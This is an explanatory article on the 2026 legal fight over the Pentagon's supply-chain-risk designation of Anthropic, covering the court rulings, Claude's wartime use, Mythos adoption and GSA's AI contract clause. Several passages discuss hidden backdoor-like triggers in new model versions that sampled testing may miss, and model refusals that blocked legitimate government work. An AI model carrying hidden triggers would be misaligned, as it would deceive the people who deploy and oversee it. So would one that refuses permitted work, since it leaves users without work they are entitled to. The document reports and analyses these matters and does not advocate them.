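The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems and networks. The order also required officials to write the restriction into all current and future contracts with defence companies. The California court dates the order to 5 March, but according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court dates it to 6 March. Either way, the 180 days ran out at the start of September.

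### The two statutes

Congress passed section 3252 in 2010 because it feared that the global trade in information technology left military systems open to attack. Two years later, Pentagon instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives a similar power to the heads of federal agencies. An early analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, found only one publicly reported use of such powers before Anthropic's designation.

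| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the power protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence or commanding forces | Information technology that agencies use, and the data on it |
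| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the supplier | Not required in advance by the statute | Required in advance, with a chance to respond, unless an urgent national security interest justifies a delay |
| Other safeguards | Consultation with purchasing officials; a report to Congress on the milder measures considered; under Pentagon rules, a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence | After an urgent exclusion, notice and a chance to respond as soon as practicable |
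| Where to sue | An ordinary federal court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |

Section 3252 refers to "an adversary", while section 4713 refers to "any person". The difference mattered a great deal to Anthropic because the government could hardly call an American company with a Top Secret facility clearance a foreign enemy. Under section 3252, it therefore had to show that a supplier could become an adversary through mutual distrust with its customer. Section 4713 does not require that showing. But both definitions contain the words "sabotage" and "maliciously", which suggest that Congress had hostile acts in mind in both statutes.

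Neither statute lets the Pentagon bar its contractors from doing unrelated business with a company. Section 4713 allows an agency to refuse contracts with a supplier and to bar subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work. Section 3252 is narrower because it covers only purchases related to national security systems.

### The case against Claude

The government's reasons came largely from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic. He dated it Monday 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the designation.

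According to Michael, the risk grew during the talks, first when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law and again when it sought a role in approving operations. He said it became unacceptable when Anthropic used the negotiations for publicity, grew "increasingly hostile" in the press and questioned Claude's use during a military operation. None of these actions is a fault in the software, so the memorandum also needed an argument about what a supplier the Pentagon distrusted could do to Claude, and that argument was much weaker.

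Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic's head of public sector work, Thiyagu Ramasamy, replied in a court declaration that the company cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The government produced no evidence to the contrary. On 17 March Michael told the California court that Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. He left that claim out of another declaration a week later, and by the summer government lawyers were writing that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

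He also warned of "drift", in which Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. That can happen to a system that keeps learning while people use it, but a deployed Claude model doesn't change until someone replaces it.

His better point was about new versions of Claude. Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software, so it has to train a new model, and training can produce behaviour that nobody can find by reading the model's weights. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, using prompts that resemble real tasks, and the government did not show that these tests were inadequate. But if a model misbehaved on one prompt in 100,000, a test using 10,000 random prompts would miss the fault about nine times out of ten. A deliberately hidden trigger could be even harder to find.

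But this is true of every developer's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The Pentagon also decides when to install a new version, so it could have kept the version it had already tested while it investigated, although it would have had to give up Hegseth's target of having new models within 30 days.

The government also relied repeatedly on Claude's refusal of prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and the refusals may have come from safeguards against biological weapons, since legitimate work on dangerous germs can resemble weapons work. Amodei told Michael during their talks that the problem was "almost resolved", and nothing in the court record suggests that the CDC suspected malice or was unhappy with how Anthropic handled it.

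The incident is fair evidence that a safeguard can unintentionally obstruct legitimate government work, and an agency may reasonably choose another product for that reason. But it does little to show that Anthropic would secretly damage its own model.

Once the claim of remote access was gone, the government's case depended mostly on distrust. At a hearing on 30 July, its lawyers emphasised the danger of guardrails that Anthropic had not disclosed, according to Parloff's (2026) live coverage in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. They had no evidence that any existed. The Pentagon had been checking its Anthropic software for tampering since March, but the government never claimed to have found any.

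### The California court on speech

Judge Rita Lin heard the California case. On 26 March she issued a preliminary injunction, which suspended Trump's and Hegseth's directives and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully switching to other suppliers. In her final ruling on 27 August, she decided nearly all the main claims in Anthropic's favour.

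Anthropic had told the court that the measures, if they took full effect, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries. One partner, with a contract worth several million dollars a year, had already switched to another model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The government answered that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was protecting the company by then. Nobody could test Anthropic's own estimate of billions while the injunction held.

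For its First Amendment claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected activity, that the government's measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for the measures. The government would then have to prove that it would have taken the same measures without that speech. The government did not contest that the measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking. It argued that a contract negotiation is not protected speech, but Lin held that Amodei had been taking part in a public debate about how governments should use AI.

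To determine why the government had acted, Lin relied partly on officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had counted the company's statements to the press as part of the risk. The directives also came the day after Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms. By contrast, Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years without any official calling them a security risk, and the private talks had been polite.

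Government lawyers said the Pentagon would have seen the same danger if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. They noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating after the company's public statements, and argued that it would probably not have done so if it had wanted to punish the company for them. Lin thought the continued negotiations helped Anthropic's case. On 4 March, the day after the designations, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." To Lin, this suggested that officials could accept the company's position in private and had punished it for arguing in public.

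The ultimatum of 24 February fits Lin's explanation less well. Two days before Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth had threatened to designate Anthropic unless it accepted "all lawful uses", which suggests that refusing the clause might have been enough to bring a designation. But a disagreement over a military contract doesn't explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a contractor could not use it for civilian work. Lin's finding of retaliation is therefore more convincing for the two directives than for the designation.

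The government also argued for a more lenient test that applies when it acts as an employer or a customer. Lin rejected it because banning private companies from dealing with each other is an exercise of power over the public, not a purchasing decision. She added that Anthropic would win under that test too. At the hearing, a government lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment.

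### The California court on procedure and the statute

Lin also found a violation of the Fifth Amendment, which guarantees due process. The measures had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for government work, so the company should have had notice and a chance to reply beforehand. A reply could have corrected Michael's mistaken belief that Anthropic could control a deployed model. Lin accepted that the government can act before doing this in a real emergency, but saw no sign of one.

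She drew on a ruling that the appeals court in Washington had issued nine days earlier. It concerned Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The court held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai notice and a chance to respond before making the listing final. Lin saw no reason to give Anthropic, an American company, less protection.

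Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract, and a supplier does not become an adversary by asking hard questions or being stubborn about terms. Otherwise, she reasoned, the Pentagon could exclude any company it found too difficult to trust, and the statute's conditions would mean nothing.

The Pentagon had also skipped steps that the law required:

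- Hegseth wrote that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the file showed that anyone had considered one. The obvious candidate was to end the contract in the ordinary way, with the help Anthropic had offered.
- His six identical letters to congressional committees left out the required discussion of milder measures.
- The risk assessment came from Michael instead of the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said that reorganisations in 2025 had given his office the job, but he did not say that anyone had changed the regulation.

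Lin concluded that the security rationale was a pretext. The Pentagon had produced its analysis after Hegseth announced the result, then changed its explanation when the claim about remote access failed. The government's later interest in Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, was also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not shown clearly enough that he lacked the authority to tell agencies to stop using a product. She also dismissed the claims against a few agencies that had not taken part.

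### The appeals court's first decision

Only the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (the D.C. Circuit) could review the section 4713 designation. Anthropic asked the court to suspend the designation until it ruled. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon was requiring the company to supply Claude for up to six months while telling contractors not to use it.

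On 8 April Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to block the designation. They weighed what they called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* notes that their order was four pages, compared with 43 for Lin's ruling in March.

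The order did not settle whether the designation was lawful. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", as Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), they also wrote that the case raised "novel and difficult questions" about the definition of a supply chain risk and the shortened procedure. They agreed to hear the case quickly.

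At the hearing on 19 May, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". But Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon reviewed Anthropic's request for reconsideration. On 4 June, the company told the court that it had received the Pentagon's answer, and later that month the judges combined a second petition with the first. The second petition probably challenged the Pentagon's refusal to reconsider.

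### Katsas's ruling and Henderson's dissent

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one against Anthropic. Judge Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Rao joined it. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) holds that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk that section 4713 covers, whether the department or one of its contractors was using Claude.

Katsas cited three main facts in support. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude to prevent tasks the company objects to. Those restrictions had stopped government users "on more than one occasion". A dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as it needed.

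The restrictions were the most important of these. Katsas described how Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution of broad principles and also blocks specific tasks, such as making biological weapons. A customer can read a list of forbidden tasks in advance, but can't be sure how a model will apply a principle such as "harm avoidance" to a situation nobody foresaw. This uncertainty is a real problem for a military planner, though it applies less clearly to Claude Gov, which the published constitution does not cover.

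The other two facts look weaker in light of the California record. The known refusals at the CDC involved a commercial model, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to Claude's use in the overseas operation. Katsas could still count the episode as a reason for uncertainty, because the Pentagon had to show only a risk that Anthropic would interfere, and judges usually defer to the executive on national security risks. Lin said she owed the government deference as well, but she found nothing to support its prediction of sabotage.

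On speech, Katsas held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. On due process, he held that prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards were enough. Section 4713 expressly allows that sequence when the need is urgent. The urgency is open to doubt, since the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude and Michael was still offering Anthropic a deal the day after the designation. The government's best answer is that removing Claude overnight might have harmed operations, while each additional week of use would have made the Pentagon more dependent on it.

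Henderson dissented, concluding that Anthropic falls outside the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. Clearinghouse's summary of the case says she argued that the company "did fall within" the definition, but this must be an error, since that was the majority's view.

The disagreement matters well beyond Anthropic because it concerns what "otherwise manipulate" means. Suppose a company sells the Army a radio that it has openly designed not to transmit on certain frequencies. If "manipulate" covers any design choice that denies the customer a function, the radio is a supply chain risk. If the word is read in light of "sabotage" and "maliciously", which come just before it, the radio is not a supply chain risk, though the Army may not want it. The second reading seems better for limits that a supplier discloses, since a buyer who knows about them can go elsewhere. The majority's reading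 is stronger where neither the supplier nor the buyer can predict what a model will refuse.

Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the court for relying on a dictionary at key points and argues that Congress's own words show it had other threats in mind. CCIA, a technology industry association that had backed Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a risk. The court's broad reading may also make companies more careful about publicising their disputes with the Pentagon, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*.

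### How both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different measures under different laws, and neither has to follow the other. Lin reviewed the directives and the designation under section 3252. The D.C. Circuit reviewed the designation under section 4713, over which Lin had no power.

| Measure | Outcome so far |
|---|---|
| Trump's order to all agencies | The California court ruled that agencies may not carry it out |
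| Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | The California court struck it down |
| Designation under section 3252 | The California court set it aside |
| Designation under section 4713 | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, so it remains in force |
| Order to remove Claude within 180 days | Still valid as far as it carries out the section 4713 designation |

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but other agencies can buy from Anthropic. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, described the same division in April, after the first two decisions.

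An aircraft maker, for example, can no longer use Claude to write maintenance software for the Air Force, but it can still use Claude to design airliner seats. Keeping military and civilian work separate may cost the company more than giving up Claude. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The lawful designation could therefore have some of the effect Hegseth intended his unlawful ban to have.

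The rulings conflict more over what happened than over the law. Lin found that the government was punishing speech, while Katsas found that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Yet Hegseth made both designations on the same day, and the Pentagon justified both largely with Michael's memorandum. The same officials also prepared both, so the conflict over the designations remains even though the president may have wanted to make an example of Anthropic while Pentagon officials simply wanted a supplier that would accept their terms.

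Other agency heads can also use Section 4713. If one made the required findings about Claude, the California ruling would not necessarily prevent a new exclusion, though Anthropic could argue that the exclusion was further retaliation.

### The petition for rehearing and the appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same three judges or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives Hegseth and other officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the advance notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with earlier cases and with Lin's ruling. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports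 Anthropic's warning that American companies could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and full appeals courts rehear very few of the cases that losing parties ask them to. However, Henderson's dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling make this petition stronger than most.

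In the California case, the government appealed against the March injunction on 2 April, but both sides asked the appeals court there to wait for the D.C. Circuit. That appeal has probably lost its purpose, because the August ruling replaced that temporary injunction with a permanent one. Lin refused to delay the permanent order even for a week. The government normally has 60 days to appeal against a final judgment, and whether it has appealed is unclear.

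If the full D.C. Circuit sided with Anthropic, the company would regain the right to compete for Pentagon contracts and to work as a subcontractor on them. The Pentagon would still not have to buy Claude, and Lin's ruling explicitly allows it to keep choosing suppliers that accept "any lawful use".

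## Government use of Anthropic's models after the ban

The Pentagon kept using Claude for months after it excluded Anthropic, including in the war with Iran. By April, one of its agencies was reportedly also using a newer Anthropic model. Trump's order of 27 February gave heavy users such as the Pentagon six months to stop, though headlines often described the use in Iran as defying the order.

### Claude in the Iran campaign

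On 28 February, within a day of the order, the Wall Street Journal published the first report that US strikes in the Middle East had used Anthropic's technology hours after the ban (cited in Abiri 2026, *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*). CBS News, the Washington Post and NBC News published further reports over the next two weeks. According to these accounts, Claude was the main AI tool of Central Command, which runs US operations in the region. It ran inside Palantir's Maven platform, where it helped to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles.

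Most of these details come from anonymous sources, but two named people confirmed that Anthropic's models were still in use. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told CNBC on 12 March that his company was "still using" Claude. Five days later Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, discussed how long it would take to replace the Anthropic products then used in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

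It is unclear how many of Claude's proposed targets US forces then struck, how often officers rejected its suggestions, or how long they spent checking them. It is also unclear whether Claude handled the outdated records behind the mistaken strike on a girls' school.

None of the reported tasks broke Anthropic's two limits, as long as people decided on each strike. The military was therefore using Claude in a large air campaign under terms that Hegseth had just called unacceptable.

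The campaign also tested Emil Michael's fear that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. US forces were using Claude against Iran while the government was trying to cut Anthropic off from much of its business, so the company had more reason than ever to obstruct the military. The government has not pointed to any interference. That is weak evidence of Anthropic's goodwill, because the company could not access the deployed model and Trump had threatened it with prosecution if it was unhelpful. But it suggests that a copy already installed on a closed network is fairly safe from interference by a hostile supplier.

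### Replacing Claude

Civilian agencies dropped Claude much faster than the Pentagon, which had declared it a security risk but kept using it the longest. According to records before the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the government's personnel office blocked access at once and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within a week. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work that used Claude.

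In February, one official admitted to Axios that replacing Claude quickly would be difficult because other companies' models were "just behind" in specialised government applications. In March, Stanley said that just starting the transition would take more than a month.

An office worker can switch chatbots in a minute, but replacing the model in a system like Maven takes longer because other software relies on its answers. For example, Claude might read a field report and return a location, time and confidence level for a program to plot on a map. Another model might list the coordinates in a different order or assign confidence levels differently. Engineers have to rewrite the instructions, run old cases through the new model and compare the results, and the Pentagon has to approve the model for classified networks. In February, no other leading model was reportedly available on those networks.

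Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers by 10 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He did not say whether the 90 per cent referred to systems, users or tasks. The 180-day limit had run out at the start of September, so even on Michael's schedule the work would finish about four weeks late. In October a Palantir executive said that the replacement was complete. Its cost is unclear.

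A four-week delay is short for a change of this size in wartime. It suggests that the Pentagon could replace Anthropic more easily than its officials had feared in February, although doing so required Anthropic's rivals to improve and accept the Pentagon's terms in the meantime.

Michael also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. He was defending his own decision, and the comparison was probably uneven, since the Pentagon had little reason to install new versions of Claude while it was removing the old ones. Another US official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. That comparison is also uneven, since the official blamed the unclassified GenAI.mil platform, which did not allow building agents or connecting a model to an inbox.

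Within days of the ban, and before the deadline, ten companies backed by the investor J2 Ventures had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Smaller AI companies benefited. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that by April generals and combatant commanders were calling defence start-ups they had previously overlooked.

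### Mythos and Project Glasswing

While the Pentagon was looking for ways to do without Claude, Anthropic developed a model that other parts of the government wanted. On 7 April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, a programme for using the new model, Mythos, in defensive cybersecurity. Mythos is unusually good at finding flaws in software, which helps defenders repair them before anyone exploits them but can also help attackers break in. Anthropic therefore gave the first version, Mythos Preview, only to selected companies and organisations, more than 40 in all, according to Axios.

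Before releasing Mythos to anyone outside the company, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies. It later gave some government partners access and paid for work to secure critical software, at no cost to national security customers. The government was interested because its own networks contain flaws and because it needed to know what a hostile state could do with a similar model. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that even officials who disliked Anthropic conceded that its tools could help national security, or harm it in the wrong hands.

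On 17 April Amodei met senior White House officials. Anthropic described the talks as "productive and constructive", and the government did not dispute this in court. They were Amodei's first talks with the administration about working together since the dispute with the Pentagon, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026).

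Around the same time, news reports said that the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies buy and run technology, was setting up "protocols" to let agencies use Mythos. But Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026) reported that the office planned no change of policy on access. The government's chief information officer had written only that officials were discussing safeguards for "potentially releasing a modified version of the model". The protocols were therefore preparation at most, and they are weak evidence that the White House had already decided to trust Anthropic.

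#### Use by the NSA and other agencies

On 19 April, Axios reported, citing two sources, that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The NSA is the part of the Pentagon that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems. Use of the model was also spreading within the Pentagon while government lawyers were arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security.

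Reuters could not immediately verify the report, but later reporting supports it. According to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), some NSA analysts learned in June that they would lose access to a later version, Mythos 5, which suggests that they already had it. They were losing access because the Trump administration had restricted exports of the model, so in this case the government, rather than the supplier, interrupted the agency's work. One source said that the NSA might still be able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements.

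NASA cut off at least some of Anthropic's services after Trump's order, but press reports cited by the California court say it began deploying Mythos in April. The court had suspended the order by then, so civilian agencies were free to deploy it.

Anthropic had briefed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main agency for protecting civilian networks, but Axios reported on 21 April that CISA had no access to Mythos, although a testing centre in the Commerce Department was reportedly trying the model. By June, officials were considering whether CISA should coordinate Mythos scans of networks across the government, according to *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (Kelley, 2026).

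The White House took a long time to choose a policy. Axios reported in late April that it was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the supply chain designation and adopt Mythos. Around the same time, the Wall Street Journal reported that the government opposed giving Mythos to more companies because computing capacity was short. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). If the Journal was right, some officials wanted to ration a product others were trying to remove. Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026) reported that in June, senior technology officials at several agencies were still complaining that nobody had told them how to obtain or use Mythos.

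### The position by December 2026

The California court's August ruling allows civilian agencies to use Anthropic's models but does not require them to return. In August 2025, Anthropic and the General Services Administration announced an agreement to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. It is unclear how many of the agencies that left in February and March have come back, or whether they could return on the old terms.

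The Pentagon's official position has not changed. In early September, a day after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick commented on Anthropic, Michael wrote on X that the company was still a supply chain risk for the department and the defence industry (Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*). Lutnick's remarks evidently conflicted with that position, because Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, described the administration as "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic. Later that month the appeals court in Washington upheld the remaining designation.

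In practice, the NSA's use of Mythos was an exception to the Pentagon's ban, whether or not anyone put it in writing. The phase-out period does not explain it, because that period was meant for removing software the department already had, and the NSA was adopting a new model. The terms are not public, so it is unclear whether the NSA accepted Anthropic's two limits and whether it still uses any version of Mythos. The limit on surveillance would matter more at the NSA than almost anywhere else in the government, though searching software for flaws would not violate it.

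### Pretext or dependence

Anthropic's supporters see the continued use as proof that the security finding was a pretext. They argue that nobody who really suspected a supplier of sabotage would let its product help choose targets in a war and then start using its next product. Judge Lin reasoned similarly about Mythos in the California case.

The government can reply that an agency may need a tool and still think it unsafe to depend on it. The agency may then keep using the tool while it develops a replacement, if stopping at once would do more harm. In a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes, the appeals court's majority similarly described the risk as coming from the "continued integration" of Claude into the Pentagon's systems.

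The government's explanation is the better one for the Iran campaign. Michael's more serious worry was a hidden fault in a future version. Officials could share that worry and still think the version they had already tested was safe enough to use for a few more months. They also moved Maven, where a fault could do the most damage, off Anthropic's models months before they finished moving the rest.

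Mythos is much harder to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, because it was the kind of new model that Michael had warned about. The government's best defence is that the NSA could use it in a way that limits the danger. If Mythos reports that a message crashes a router, an engineer can test the claim by sending the message. A sabotaged model might omit some flaws, but an agency that kept its other tools would be no worse off than before. A model that summarises intelligence for a commander is harder to check, and its mistakes may kill people within minutes.

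That defence is hard to reconcile with the finding Hegseth had to make to exclude Anthropic, that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Confining a model to work that people can verify, and keeping it away from operations, is less intrusive, and the NSA seems to have done roughly that.

Dependence on a single supplier is also not enough to justify removing Claude altogether, and the Pentagon needs a reason specific to Anthropic. Michael told reporters in September that relying on one model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", since any supplier might fall behind. He was right, but the remedy is to add suppliers. If the Pentagon used Claude alongside eight alternatives, it would depend on Anthropic less than it did in February and have one more model to fall back on than it has now.

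The government objected to Anthropic's refusal to accept "all lawful uses", which the appeals court treated as the real ground for the exclusion. Buying Mythos to search for software flaws is consistent with that objection, because neither of Anthropic's limits restricts that work. The officials who wanted Mythos may have cared about a different task from the officials who wanted Claude out of Maven. But an objection to a supplier's terms is a reason to choose another supplier, whether or not anyone believes that Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

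## Rules for all suppliers: the procurement clause and Congress

The Pentagon negotiated with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google one at a time and got a different result from each. A general rule would apply the same terms to every supplier. In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the government, wrote such a rule for AI contracts, and Congress considered others in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027. GSA at first demanded that suppliers allow their AI to be used for any lawful purpose, as the Pentagon had, but dropped the demand after suppliers objected.

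### The draft of 6 March

GSA released its draft clause, numbered 552.239-7001, a week after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. The agency meant it for the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of pre-negotiated contracts that other agencies order from. The draft is dated February, so GSA had probably written much of it before the ban, although Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* treats the Anthropic dispute as the background to the draft. Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon to include similar language in its contracts in January.

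GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The clause would have overridden any conflicting supplier terms or policies. Under it, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". OpenAI's published terms leave open whether a safeguard may block a lawful request, but the clause would have settled that question in the government's favour.

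Two provisions softened the draft. Suppliers would not have had to retrain a model or alter its weights, so refusals that came from training could have stayed. An agency placing an order could also have agreed with the supplier to revise the licence and the rule on refusals, which would have let it accept the developer's limits.

A supplier would have had trouble enforcing any limit it did keep. GSA required "eyes off" handling of government data, which meant the supplier's staff could look at prompts and answers only when strictly necessary to run the service or respond to an incident. Checking whether an agency was following a usage policy would probably not have qualified.

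### Why GSA retreated

Many companies that sell AI to the government don't make the model. The law firm Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company gets its model through a standard online agreement that it can't negotiate, but the March draft would have made it responsible for the developer's compliance with every provision. If the developer's safeguards blocked a lawful request, the company would have been in breach of its contract, and there would have been little it could do about it.

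Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, list the industry's main complaints. Contractors objected to the clause's breadth, its unlimited licence, and its ban on foreign AI components, which would have covered open-source software and published research. They also objected to GSA issuing the draft through a routine update to its schedule contracts. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) notes that this left very little time for comments.

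GSA moved the deadline for comments from 20 March to 3 April, postponed the clause, and published a much narrower version on 17 June. It said it had revised the clause in response to the concerns it received. Most of those concerns were commercial, so the revision doesn't show that GSA had accepted a developer's right to restrict the government on grounds of safety or conscience.

Unlike GSA, the Pentagon did not retreat, probably because it was dealing directly with a handful of developers, each of which could change its own model and terms. GSA was writing for a market with many resellers, who could not promise to remove other companies' safeguards.

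### What the June draft changed

The new draft dropped the phrase "any lawful Government purpose" and the rule against refusals. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the government could use a model only for the purposes and within the scope of work in the contract or order. The licence also covered only the commercially available features that the work required.

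GSA kept more of the March draft than these changes suggest. The licence was still "irrevocable", as Venable (2026) noted, so a supplier that discovered a misuse could complain but not withdraw the licence while the work continued. The clause still overrode conflicting supplier policies, according to an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). GSA also removed the freedom to revise the terms order by order, so any adjustment now needed written authorisation from the contracting officer, the official who signs for the government.

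GSA became stricter in one respect. A 2025 executive order tells agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles", which include truthfulness and political neutrality. In March, suppliers had to make "commercial efforts" to comply, but by June they had to "ensure" compliance. Pullin and colleagues warned that this could cause trouble for suppliers whose models have built-in content moderation, and advised them to record the government requests their models declined.

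### One request under both drafts

Suppose a benefits agency orders a document analysis tool from a reseller. An official then wants the tool to go through location records bought from a data broker and flag claimants who seem to live somewhere other than their stated address. Assume this is lawful, but the developer of the model inside the tool forbids tracking people's location without their consent.

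Under the March draft, the agency could go ahead whatever its order said, because the purpose is lawful and the clause overrides the developer's policy. If a classifier blocked the request, the reseller would have to get the developer to switch it off. But the developer had no contract with the government and could close the reseller's account for breaking the developer's terms. The agency would then have a claim against the reseller, a small company, but would still not have the analysis it needed.

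Under the June draft, the result depends first on what the agency ordered. If the order covers only summarising claim forms, the location check is outside the licence, and the official needs a new order or an amendment. If it covers detecting fraud in general, the agency has a much better argument that a policy forbidding the work it paid for conflicts with its licence, and that the clause prevails over the policy. The reseller can reply that the licence covers only commercially available features, and that no commercial customer gets a version that tracks people.

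| | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| The order covers only summarising forms | Use allowed | Use outside the licence |
| The order covers fraud detection in general | Use allowed | Probably allowed, though the reseller can dispute it |
| A classifier blocks the request | The reseller must get the block removed | No express duty to remove it |
| The model refuses because of its training | No duty to retrain it | No express duty to retrain it |

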